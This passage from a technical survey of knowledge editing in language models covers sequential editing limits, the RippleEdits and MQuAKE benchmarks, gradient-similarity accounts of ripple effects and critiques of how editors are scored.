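A = K₀K₀ᵀ + Σ kkᵀ and B = Σ (v − W₀k)kᵀ,

where W₀ is the original matrix, K₀ holds the old keys, and k and v are the key and value of each edit. (This leaves out two optional weights on old and new facts.) After every edit, the matrix should equal W₀ + BA⁻¹, which is exactly what one batch containing all the edits would produce. The guarantee holds for a single layer, or for several layers edited independently. It doesn't strictly cover MEMIT's usual procedure, in which changes to one layer affect the targets for the next.

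These limits assume that keys and values stay bounded in size, an assumption that fails once a model starts to collapse. The experimental results still followed the same order. On Llama 3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000.

The new method also reached 10,000 sequential edits without collapsing. These are its results with MEMIT's objective on Qwen3-8B:

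| CounterFact edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

The exam scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests only about 200 questions, so the two-point drop on MMLU could be due to chance.

This score probably requires the dataset's answer to rank first, so the locality figures aren't falls from 100. On that kind of test, Liu and colleagues measured only 14.8 for an older, unedited Qwen model. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, locality fell by 2.5 points, more than a fifth of its value at 1,000 edits.

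## Testing the facts that follow from an edit

If the Louvre were in Rome, it would also be in Italy, and a visitor would have to go to Rome to see the *Mona Lisa*. Locality scores treat everything outside the edit as something to preserve, so they can't test whether a model draws such conclusions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests this.

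The RippleEdits benchmark treats a model's knowledge as a large set of fact triples. The ripple effect of an edit is the set of triples that the model would have to add, change or delete to match a world in which the edit is true. Its size varies a lot between edits. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language people speak in Rome and many other facts, while giving the musician Prince another sibling would change far fewer. Because the full set can be huge, RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object.

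### Six criteria and one new sibling

Cohen and colleagues explain their criteria with an edit that makes a man named Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince:

| Criterion | Test question | Correct answer after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
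| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Under the first four criteria, the edit should change the model's answer. Logical generalization depends on the properties of a relation. "Sibling" is symmetric, so if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, Prince is also Carminowe's sibling. Both kinds of compositionality chain the edited fact to another one, as do the multi-hop questions in MQuAKE. Compositionality I starts at the edited subject and continues from the new object to a fact about Carminowe. Compositionality II starts at a different entity, here a record label, and reaches the edited subject on the way.

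The last two criteria cover facts that should stay the same. One of them, relation specificity, tests other facts about the edited subject, which CounterFact's neighborhood prompts leave out.

### From Wikidata to a test question

The paper's abstract gives the size of RippleEdits as 5,000 edits, but its data table lists 4,000. Half of the 4,000 insert facts that Wikidata's editors added or changed in the 250 days after July 2022, which older models could not have learned. Another 1,000 edits concern randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 concern popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022. The random and popular edits are false because the program replaces the true object with another object of the same relation. For example, Bill Gates's spouse might change from Melinda Gates to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina.

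To derive the test questions, Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations. For each one, they listed by hand the relations that depend on it and wrote rules for computing the new answers. The list for "mother", for example, includes siblings, aunts and uncles. Questions about relations on the list test logical generalization, and questions about other relations test relation specificity. For the two kinds of composition, a program searches Wikidata for facts that start from the new object or lead to the edited subject. Hand-written templates such as "The date of birth of … is" turn the results into prompts. This gives about 19 to 27 questions per edit.

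Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions and judged all of them sound and 98.5% grammatical. They counted a question as sound whenever its subject and answer were the right kinds of thing for the relation. This check would have caught a city listed as someone's sibling, but not a consequence that doesn't follow from its edit.

Before scoring an editor, they dropped every edit that had failed, since a failed edit has no consequences to test. They also dropped every question whose original answer the model couldn't give before the edit. If a model can't name a woman's children, it can't name someone's new siblings after an edit makes her that person's mother, and this failure isn't evidence about the edit. On GPT-J, this second filter left only 33% of the questions about recent facts, compared with 76% of those about popular subjects. Different models are therefore scored on different questions,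 so comparisons between them are rough.

The model then generates up to 20 tokens and passes if any name for the correct answer appears among them, even if a wrong name appears too.

### How the first editors did

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although not in every combination. They give the average accuracy as 38 to 66, while the averages in their tables go up to 71.4. These are ROME's results on GPT-J:

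| Criterion | Recent | Random | Popular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | 15.2 | 53.8 | 5.5 |
| Compositionality I | 29.5 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| Compositionality II | 50.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 90.3 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| Preservation | 99.4 | 15.2 | 99.0 |
| Relation specificity | 60.0 | 39.4 | 22.3 |
| Average | 57.5 | 48.8 | 48.4 |

Subject aliasing, the easiest criterion, inflates the averages. It is close to an ordinary test of rewording, and every editor scored at least 86.8 on it with every model. Preservation was also near 100 on two of the three sets. Without these two criteria, ROME's average for popular subjects falls from 48.4 to 23.2.

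Logical generalization fell from 53.8 for random subjects to 5.5 for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular subject is harder for a model to incorporate because more facts depend on it. The filter may also contribute to the drop, since it removed about two thirds of the questions for random subjects but only a quarter of those for popular ones. The low preservation score for random subjects is based on few questions, only 0.4 per edit even before filtering.

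The relation specificity scores are the most worrying for locality. The unedited model would score 100, because the filter keeps only questions it answers correctly. On GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 37.6 across the three sets, which means that after a successful edit the model got more than 60% of these facts about the same subject wrong, although the edit should not have changed them. MEMIT scored 39.1 and MEND 34.4.

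ROME's average score rose with model size, from the smallest GPT-2 model tested (345 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX. These models are now old, so the scores themselves are mainly of historical interest.

### Which failures are false beliefs

Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failed answers for each of several combinations of model and editing method. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, 27% of the failures were the old answer and 31% were non-answers such as "unknown" or "a mystery". The other 42% were wrong objects or unrelated text.

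The old answers are inconsistent with the model's answers about the edited facts themselves. The filter kept only edits for which the model gives the new fact when asked directly, but in these cases it answers the related question as if the old fact still held. Most of the old answers are probably true of the real world, since half the edits in the benchmark are false and the other half often add facts without contradicting old ones. These inconsistencies can't come from questions about relation specificity, where the old answer is correct.

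If the edited model abstains on a question about a fact that should have stayed the same, the edit has made it less able to recall that fact, although an abstention is not a false belief.

Only the remaining 42% of these failures can be collateral falsehoods, and that share includes unrelated text, which doesn't count. One wrong completion is also weak evidence of a belief, so 42% is an upper limit on the share of these failures that are false beliefs. The corresponding figure for ROME on LLaMA 7B was 34.5%, with more abstentions.

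An answer scored as correct can still be false. If an edit falsely makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince, a model that passes the logical generalization test will also list Prince as a sibling of Carminowe. A high RippleEdits score on the random and popular sets therefore means that the model has adopted more falsehoods that agree with each other, which would make a malicious edit more convincing.

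### Stating the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues compared these editors with a much simpler method that doesn't change any weights. It puts the new fact before the question in a sentence that begins "Imagine that". These are the results for LLaMA 7B on popular subjects:

| Criterion | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 37.4 | 85.1 |
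| Compositionality II | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Average of all six | 49.4 | 81.3 |

This suggests that the model can work out many of the consequences, but that the weight edit does not use this ability. The two columns may cover slightly different questions, because the filter depends on which edits succeeded, but this difference is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

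The model scored 78.0 on relation specificity with its weights unchanged, so the 22-point loss comes from the added sentence. Some of ROME's much larger loss might likewise reflect how the model handles a surprising claim about its subject, rather than damage to stored facts.

Adding the fact to the prompt also changes the kind of mistake a model makes. Of LLaMA's failures with this method, 71% were abstentions and 18% were wrong or unrelated answers. The larger GPT-3 scored 31.0 on logical generalization for popular subjects, partly because it often declined to answer. In a separate sample of 100 logical generalization questions, GPT-3 abstained on 49% and LLaMA on 28%.

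Putting the new fact in the prompt is a fair test of what a model can infer, but it can't replace an edit because it works only when the prompt includes the fact.

### Why some consequences spread and others don't

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed that an edit spreads to facts that depend on the same weights. They measured this with gradients. The gradient of a fact gives, for every weight, how fast the probability of the correct answer changes as that weight increases. For two facts x and y with questions q and original answers a, they compute

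similarity(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

There is a simple reason to expect this to work. Suppose someone changes the weights by a small step ε∇P(a_x | q_x), which makes the first answer more probable. The probability of the second answer then changes by approximately

ε × |∇P(a_x | q_x)| × |∇P(a_y | q_y)| × similarity(x, y).

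So a high similarity means that making one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. But this holds only for small steps along the gradient, and ROME and MEMIT compute their changes differently. They also install new answers, while the similarity is calculated from the old ones. Whether the similarity predicts their ripple effects therefore needs testing.

Qin and colleagues tested the similarity measure on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, mainly with the popular edits from RippleEdits. They compared the similarity with how often the edited model gave the correct consequence in 50 sampled answers, and with how much the edit raised that answer's probability. The correlation reached 0.85. For facts that should stay the same, they found no significant correlation between the similarity and the change in probability.

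The 0.85 correlation may overstate how well the measure predicts individual consequences. The results fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high overall correlation even if the relationship within each is weak.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) offers some independent support. It divided edits to GPT-J into three groups by gradient similarity and tested five editors on them. With most editors, an edit's consequences spread further when similarity was higher. The link between similarity and damage to other facts was weaker.

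Some of Qin and colleagues' most interesting cases show that similarity doesn't track logic. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" in both. (The paper's abstract attributes failures on negation to low similarity, which is the opposite of what its own section on negation reports.)

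In a related failure, the model answers "Syria" when asked about DiCaprio's language, although the correct answer after the edit would be "Arabic". Here, too, the wrong answer had the higher gradient similarity to the edit. Over-attention to the edited subject may be another cause of such errors.

Low similarity goes with the opposite problem, in which the edit doesn't spread. Qin and colleagues edited facts in Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one language and asked about the same facts in the other. The similarities were mostly near zero, and the model seldom gave the new answer.

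Gradient similarity thus seems to predict which answers will change together, whether or not they should. Qin and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational and that they haven't used it to develop a better editing method.

### Editing the consequences as well

If an edit doesn't spread to the facts that follow from it, an editor can work out those facts first and write them into the model along with the original fact. ChainEdit (2025) uses logical rules for this. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* introduces Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), which lists, for each edit, the facts that should change and the facts that should stay the same.

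Writing several related facts into one layer causes a difficulty. A locate-then-edit method needs a single matrix Ŵ that sends each key k to its value v. For any two facts i and j, this means that v_i − v_j = Ŵ(k_i − k_j), and therefore

‖v_i − v_j‖ ≤ ‖Ŵ‖ × ‖k_i − k_j‖.

If two keys are close together but need very different values, Ŵ has to be large, and a large change to the matrix puts other facts at risk. JNO therefore chooses all the values together, by minimizing

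Σ −log P(o_i* | v_i) + α Σ (1 + d_i) ‖v_i − Wk_i‖² + β Σ s_ij ‖v_i − v_j‖².

The first sum is small when each value makes the model give its new object, o_i*. The second limits how far the layer's output moves, more strictly when a key resembles the key of a fact that should stay the same (d_i is the highest such similarity). The third keeps values close together when their keys are close, because s_ij grows as the keys get closer. The numbers α and β set the strength of the two penalties.

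Before making an edit, JNO checks whether the chosen values produce the intended answers. It rejects the edit if the main fact or more than one of its consequences fails this check. Otherwise, it makes the edit with a projection like AlphaEdit's.

The paper compares ten editors on 839 popular edits from RippleEdits, made in groups of ten. These are five of them on Llama 3 8B:

| Editor | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
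| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| ChainEdit | 98.9 | 62.7 | 67.1 | 55.6 |
| SUIT | 98.7 | 61.6 | 68.5 | 58.2 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

All the editors, including those not designed for it, received the consequences as additional edits. That probably explains much of ROME's improvement over the early results. On GPT-J, it scored 52.6 on logical generalization, compared with 5.5 for popular subjects in 2023. The scores in the table therefore measure how well an editor writes a group of related facts, and give little evidence of whether one edit spreads by itself. The paper acknowledges that holding back some consequences would test generalization better.

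It does include an experiment on GPT-J in which the editors received only the original edit. AlphaEdit, the newer editor, got 66.8% of the consequences right, compared with 60.5% for ROME. But it also turned 71.2% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same from right to wrong, compared with 65.9% for ROME.

SUIT does very well on ordinary locality. It removes shared directions from the key and restricts the change in the hidden state to two directions, one meant to raise the new object's score and the other to lower the old object's. Park and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B and measured specificity on facts the model already knew. SUIT scored 74.2 and AlphaEdit 31.0. On RippleEdits, they describe SUIT only as competitive with or better than existing editors, and in the table above its lead over AlphaEdit on relation specificity is 2.5 points. The experiments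 differ in several ways, but a large gain on neighborhood prompts needn't bring a similar gain on other facts about the edited subject.

The parts of JNO do roughly what their design suggests. Removing the second sum lowered relation specificity from 72.4 to 56.1, and removing the third lowered logical generalization from 72.1 to 61.2. Dropping the final check and accepting every edit lowered logical generalization to 66.4, which is harder to explain. The check had rejected only 3.7% of the edits, so those edits alone could account for at most about 3.7 of the 5.7 points lost. The rest may come from damage they did to other edits in the sequence.

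### Which facts should change?

All of these tests need someone to decide what follows from an edit. For example, one edit makes the German chemist Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen. If he emigrated, he was still born in Cologne, but if the edit corrects a mistake about who he was, a Canadian birthplace becomes more likely. The edit contains only the new citizenship, so it doesn't show which interpretation is right.

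Hase and colleagues argue that this is a fundamental problem. Knowledge editing is a form of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a theory. New information often fits several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed comparing such worlds by how similar they are to the actual one, but it is often unclear which is most similar.

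What follows from a fact also depends on what else a person believes. If biologists report that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, experts could reasonably disagree about how likely it is to be venomous. Averaging their estimates doesn't always help, because if half say 10% and half say 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes.

The problem is worst for edits that change a model's most basic beliefs. A researcher might test, for example, whether an editor can make a model believe that the moon is made of cheese. Nobody can write a reliable answer key for what follows from that edit, because it doesn't settle questions such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

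RippleEdits contains a small version of the same problem. One of its example rules is that a person has the same mother as their sibling. This rule can be used to infer either that Prince has Carminowe's mother or that Carminowe has Prince's. But the example for relation specificity requires Prince's mother to stay the same, which fits only the second inference. The two men could also be half-brothers with different mothers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a program could determine which facts an edit should affect.

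One answer to the objection is that many consequences are fairly certain. If Prince has a new sibling, so does Prince Roger Nelson, because they are the same person. The answers to the chained questions are also fairly certain as long as the other facts in the chain stay fixed. But a benchmark limited to such cases would leave out many of the consequences that people care about. Cohen and colleagues give the example that an edit to Lionel Messi's team might also change his country of residence. A football player who joins a club in another country will probably move there, but this doesn't follow logically from joining the club.

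Researchers can also have candidate questions checked. JNO's developers audited the lists of facts for 200 RippleEdits edits and found that 95.1% of those marked for change and 96.8% of those marked for preservation were valid. Such an audit catches plain mistakes, but it doesn't help when a question has no right answer.

### A world with known consequences

Hase and colleagues addressed this problem by creating a setting in which they could compute what should follow from an edit. They used Wikidata facts to write 204 million tokens of simple sentences and trained an 83-million-parameter model on them from scratch. In this data, some facts make others more likely. For example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation, and their birthplace affects their likely citizenship.

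A separate Bayesian model supplies the correct probabilities. It counts how often each fact appears in the training text and treats an edit as a large number of new observations. To update a dependent fact, it averages over the facts that could have led to it:

P(citizenship) = Σ P(citizenship | birthplace) × P(birthplace).

For example, using made-up figures, suppose that after an edit a model assigns a 95% probability to Bosch having been born in Toronto and 5% to Cologne. If 90% of people born in Toronto are Canadian and 2% of those born in Cologne are, the model should assign a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 86%, to his being Canadian. It would be wrong to assign 100%, or to still assign more than 50% to his being German.

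Hase and colleagues then edited the language model by fine-tuning a small addition to its MLP weights. In one edit, they changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. According to the Bayesian model, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model didn't make this change.

These are the overall results for edits that should have changed a dependent fact. Accuracy is agreement with the Bayesian model's most likely answer:

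| Fact | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

These edits would score almost perfectly on a locality test that covered only other subjects. But the edited model inferred almost none of the facts about the subject that follow from the edit. Its probabilities for these dependent facts differed from the correct ones by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 before the edit.

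Hase and colleagues doubt that ordinary editing could do much better by luck. Training on a fixed body of text teaches a model to predict the next token but never requires it to learn how to revise its beliefs, so it's unclear why a few more steps of similar training on one sentence should produce a sensible revision.

This result comes from a tiny language model that didn't seem to have learned even the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and Hase and colleagues say that editing might work better with a larger one. They also tried only one editing method. Most importantly, although the testbed makes the question precise, its answers are correct only relative to the Bayesian model they chose. That model estimates a person's birthplace only from sentences about birthplaces, so it assumes that a change to Bosch's citizenship wouldn't affect his birthplace. A model that also used citizenship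 as evidence of birthplace would give a different answer.

### When a score rewards no change

Any score that measures agreement with the unedited model counts correct consequences as errors if the test includes them. Here is how two edited models would do on four questions after an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome:

| Question | Unedited model | Model that draws the consequences | Model that changes only the edited fact |
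| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which country is the Louvre in? | France | Italy | France |
| Which city is the *Mona Lisa* in? | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| Which city is Notre-Dame in? | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| When did the Louvre open? | 1793 | 1793 | 1793 |
| Agreement with the unedited model | 100% | 50% | 100% |

More generally, if a share p of the questions should get new answers, a perfectly consistent model scores 1 − p. The standard neighborhood test mostly avoids this problem because its prompts concern other subjects, for which p is close to zero. The problem grows as researchers add questions closer to the edit, where they also need to look for damage.

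In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) use "ripple effect" only for unwanted side effects and say that editors aim to eliminate it completely. Their measure averages the change in the model's performance over the facts in a knowledge graph, except the edited ones. If the model correctly concludes from an edit that the Louvre is in Italy, it performs worse on the original fact, and the measure counts this as damage. To save time, they test mainly facts that the model represents similarly to the edited fact, and these could easily include its consequences.

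Wang and colleagues' remedy is to find the facts whose scores changed most after the edit and retrain the model on the original versions. This could repair damage, but it could also teach the model that the Louvre is in France while the model still places the museum in Rome. They report that the method reduced the ripple effect by 54.75% compared with the best existing editor. That figure counts both repaired damage and any correct consequences of the edit that the retraining reversed, so some of the improvement may be new inconsistencies.

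## Multi-hop questions that depend on the edited fact

An edited model can state a new fact correctly and still answer as if the old one were true when a question depends on the new fact only indirectly. Suppose an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. To answer "Who is married to the British prime minister?", the model must combine the new fact with another, that Sunak's wife is Akshata Murty. RippleEdits includes some multi-hop questions like this, and MQuAKE consists entirely of them.

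### How MQuAKE tests a chain

MQuAKE has 9,218 items with counterfactual edits and 1,868 items with facts that changed in the real world. Each item is a chain of two to four facts (or "hops"), in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. The developers kept only chains whose facts GPT-J could recall one at a time. They then changed one or more of the facts and worked out the new final answer.

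Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *K-Edit*, use the prime minister's wife to illustrate how an edited model typically fails:

| Question | Correct answer after the edit | Edited model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the British prime minister? | Rishi Sunak | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is Rishi Sunak's wife? | Akshata Murty | Akshata Murty |
| Who is the British prime minister's wife? | Akshata Murty | Carrie Johnson |

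The model is inconsistent, because its first two answers together contradict the third.

An item can also change several facts in its chain. In one item, the question is where the broadcaster of the television series *True Detective* has its headquarters. Two edits change the broadcaster from HBO to ABC and ABC's headquarters from New York to Los Angeles, so the correct answer is Los Angeles.

MQuAKE has three measures. Edit-wise accuracy is the share of edited facts that the model gives when asked directly. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of items for which it gets every fact in the new chain right when asked about each separately. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of items for which it answers the full question correctly. The model in the table would pass the first two measures and fail the third.

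Each item has three wordings of the full question, and the model passes if it answers any of them correctly. This is lenient because a model with an independent 20% chance on each wording would pass 49% of the items, although in practice its three answers are probably correlated.

### GPT-J's results in 2023

These are GPT-J's multi-hop accuracies on the counterfactual items, as first published in *MQuAKE* and still quoted by Markowitz and colleagues. Each editor made the edits for one item at a time:

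| GPT-J | Direct answer | With chain-of-thought prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited, scored on the old answers | 43.4 | 42.1 |
| MEND | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| MEMIT | 8.1 | 12.3 |
| ROME | 7.6 | 18.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.6 | 1.9 |

On the real-world items, most of the editors achieved nearly perfect edit-wise accuracy, but multi-hop accuracy again fell sharply.

An editor can do well on the standard scores even when the edited model fails most multi-hop questions. In Markowitz and colleagues' comparison on a CounterFact-based dataset, single MEMIT edits to GPT-J had an efficacy of 99.8, a paraphrase score of 95.2 and a neighborhood score of 81.7. After MEMIT edits, the model answered 8.1% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

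The unedited model's 43.4% is only a rough guide to how well an edited model could do. GPT-J's training data may have stated directly that Carrie Johnson was the prime minister's wife, in which case the model could answer the old question without combining separate facts. After the edit, it has no such direct association for the new answer, and the old association remains and can still lead it to the old answer.

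Chain-of-thought prompting makes the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. It more than doubled ROME's accuracy, probably because once the model has written "Rishi Sunak", it only has to recall who his wife is. ROME's accuracy was still less than half of the unedited model's.

Accuracy falls further when the model receives the edits for many items at once. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested MEMIT on Llama 3 8B with chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy was 18.0% with one item's edits, 11.4% with the edits for 100 items and 6.3% with the edits for all 2,002 items in the test set.

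### Why an edited fact goes unused

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, attribute part of the problem to the layer that ROME edits. One of their examples is the question of which country the tallest building in the world is in. For the model to answer without writing out any steps, its earlier layers have to identify the building as the Burj Khalifa and its later layers have to recall the country. If the model identifies the building too late, the layers that could have supplied the country have already run, a failure called "hopping too late".

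The best layer for an edit therefore depends on which fact it changes. An edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building has to act early, so that later layers can recall that the tower is in France. An edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain has to act late, because ROME computes its key from the name "Burj Khalifa", which doesn't appear in the question. The edit can work only if the model forms a similar key before the edited layer.

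He and colleagues tested this with ROME on GPT-J, using 240 two-hop questions with the first fact edited and 359 with the second fact edited. Their prompts encouraged the model to answer directly. The last column gives the neighborhood score for the same choice of layers, from a separate test on 100 CounterFact records:

| Edited layers | First fact edited: recalls it | First fact edited: two-hop question | Second fact edited: recalls it | Second fact edited: two-hop question | Neighborhood score |
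| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 96.7 | 27.9 | 88.5 | 12.5 | 50.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

When only one layer is edited, accuracy on the two kinds of question shows opposite trends, as the account predicts. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowered accuracy from 28.3% to 3.3% on questions whose first fact was edited, but raised it from 3.9% to 10.0% on questions whose second fact was edited. Accuracy rose on the second kind even though the model recalled the edited fact itself far less often after the edit at layer 20.

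Edits to later layers are harder to recall because they depend more on wording. He and colleagues compared the subject's key in the original prompt with its key in a reworded one. The average cosine similarity between the two fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. A late edit may therefore be at the right layer for a multi-hop question but have a key that doesn't match the one the question produces.

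Layer order explains only some of the failures. When the first fact was edited at layer 5, the model recalled the edited fact 92.5% of the time and the other fact 90.8% of the time, but it answered only 28.3% of the two-hop questions correctly. Some of these failures occur because the edit is too strong. When asked which country the tallest building is in, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower", the edit's new object, instead of naming a country.

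To measure this, He and colleagues removed the intermediate answer from the model's output and checked whether the correct answer then came first. Among the cases where it did, the intermediate answer had ranked above the correct one in 3.2% for the unedited model and 29.8% after an edit at layer 5. These percentages are rough, since the counts behind them don't match the accuracies the paper reports for the same edits.

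### Repeating the edit in other layers

To fix this, He and colleagues write the same fact into several layers, so that a copy is available wherever the model uses it. They ran ROME separately on each layer of the original model and put all the edited matrices into one model. With six layers, average accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%.

The whole gain came from questions whose second fact was edited. Accuracy on questions whose first fact was edited fell from 28.3% to 23.3%, and the share of correct answers blocked by the intermediate answer rose to 55.8%.

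I suspect that part of the gain comes from models giving the edit's new object too readily, rather than from better reasoning. When an edit changes the second fact, the new object is also the final answer, so after the Burj Khalifa edit, a model that outputs "Spain" too readily will pass. The neighborhood score of 17.0 suggests that models with six edited layers have this problem, because they ranked the new object above the true answer on 83% of prompts about other subjects.

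The model also got worse at recalling the first fact, which hadn't been edited. It identified that fact (the tallest building, for example) 74.9% of the time with the second fact edited at layer 5, but only 50.1% of the time with six layers edited. Its text also became much more repetitive. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the method maintains "language quality".

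Markowitz and colleagues instead write some of the chained facts into the model as further edits. After the edit about Sunak, their method, K-Edit, also edits the model's completion of "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is". It treats "United Kingdom Prime Minister" as the subject, so the key comes from the word "Minister" instead of "Kingdom". K-Edit raised MEMIT's multi-hop accuracy on GPT-J from 8.1% to 14.5% and left its neighborhood score almost unchanged.

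Some of that improvement came from extra edits that taught the model the relationships used in the test questions. When Markowitz and colleagues left those relationships out, accuracy was only 11.5%, so about half of the gain carried over to chains that the extra edits didn't cover.

### Edits that break another item's answer

Running all 9,218 counterfactual items takes a lot of compute, so many papers use a sample of 3,000. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that for 998 items in this sample, an edit belonging to another item changes the correct answer, but the answer key doesn't account for the change.

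Suppose one item makes Sunak prime minister and expects Akshata Murty as the answer, while another changes Sunak's wife to someone else. Each answer key is correct if a researcher makes only that item's edits. If the researcher makes both sets of edits, a model that correctly applies them all fails the first item, while a model that ignores the edit about Sunak's wife passes it. This fault doesn't affect GPT-J's results above, which came from editing one item at a time, but it makes results for large batches unreliable.

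*DeepEdit* introduced two replacements. MQuAKE-2002 leaves out the 998 faulty items. MQuAKE-hard has 429 items, each with a chain of four edited facts. *MQuAKE* also revised its own sample in 2024, and *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audited the benchmark again and produced another corrected version.

Removing the faulty items also made the test easier. A longer chain has more facts that another item's edit might change, so the filter removed far more of the long questions. Of the 1,000 questions of each length in the original sample, MQuAKE-2002 keeps 966 with two hops, 625 with three and 411 with four. So a higher score on MQuAKE-2002 is weak evidence that an editor has improved.

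The fall in MEMIT's accuracy from 18.0% to 6.3% came from MQuAKE-2002, so conflicting answers can't explain it.

### What a correct final answer proves

A model can also reach the right answer without reasoning through the chain, by repeating an answer it was recently taught in an edit. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, found that in 1,852 of the 3,000 items, the final answer is the new object of one of the edits.

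*PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposed hop-wise accuracy to catch such cases. The model breaks the question into smaller ones and answers each one. A program extracts these answers and counts the item as correct only if the whole sequence matches the intended chain.

This matters a great deal for MeLLo, an editor introduced with the MQuAKE benchmark. MeLLo stores edits as sentences outside the model. The model first answers each smaller question itself. A program then looks up the most similar stored edit, and the model changes its answer if the edit contradicts it.

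One of Gu and colleagues' examples is a question about the head of state of the country that the band Buckcherry comes from. The model correctly identified the country as the United States. MeLLo then retrieved the stored fact that the country's head of state was Joe Biden. The model detected no conflict, used "Joe Biden" as the answer to the subquestion about the band's country, and gave it as the final answer. The final answer was correct, even though the model never generated a subquestion about the head of state.

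On the real-world items, MeLLo with Llama 2 7B had a multi-hop accuracy of 97.7% but a hop-wise accuracy of 0.21%, so it almost always reached the right final answer without getting the intermediate steps right. This shortcut was especially easy because each item has only one edit, and if MeLLo's memory holds only that edit, every search retrieves it. With all 96 distinct real-world edits in memory, multi-hop accuracy fell to 62.6%.

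Hop-wise accuracy can be too strict. Liu and colleagues point out that someone could ask for the First Lady of the United States directly, without first asking who the president is. This reasonable approach would be scored as wrong if the intended chain goes through the president. The measure also requires written steps, so it can't assess a model that answers directly. Even when a model writes steps, they may not be the ones that produced its answer.

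Weight edits do badly on this measure as well. With only one item's edits applied at a time, Llama 3 8B edited with ROME answered 15.3% of MQuAKE-2002 correctly when prompted to reason step by step, but followed the intended chain of reasoning on only 6.5%. On MQuAKE-hard, the figures were 4.2% and 0%.

### Editors that keep facts outside the weights

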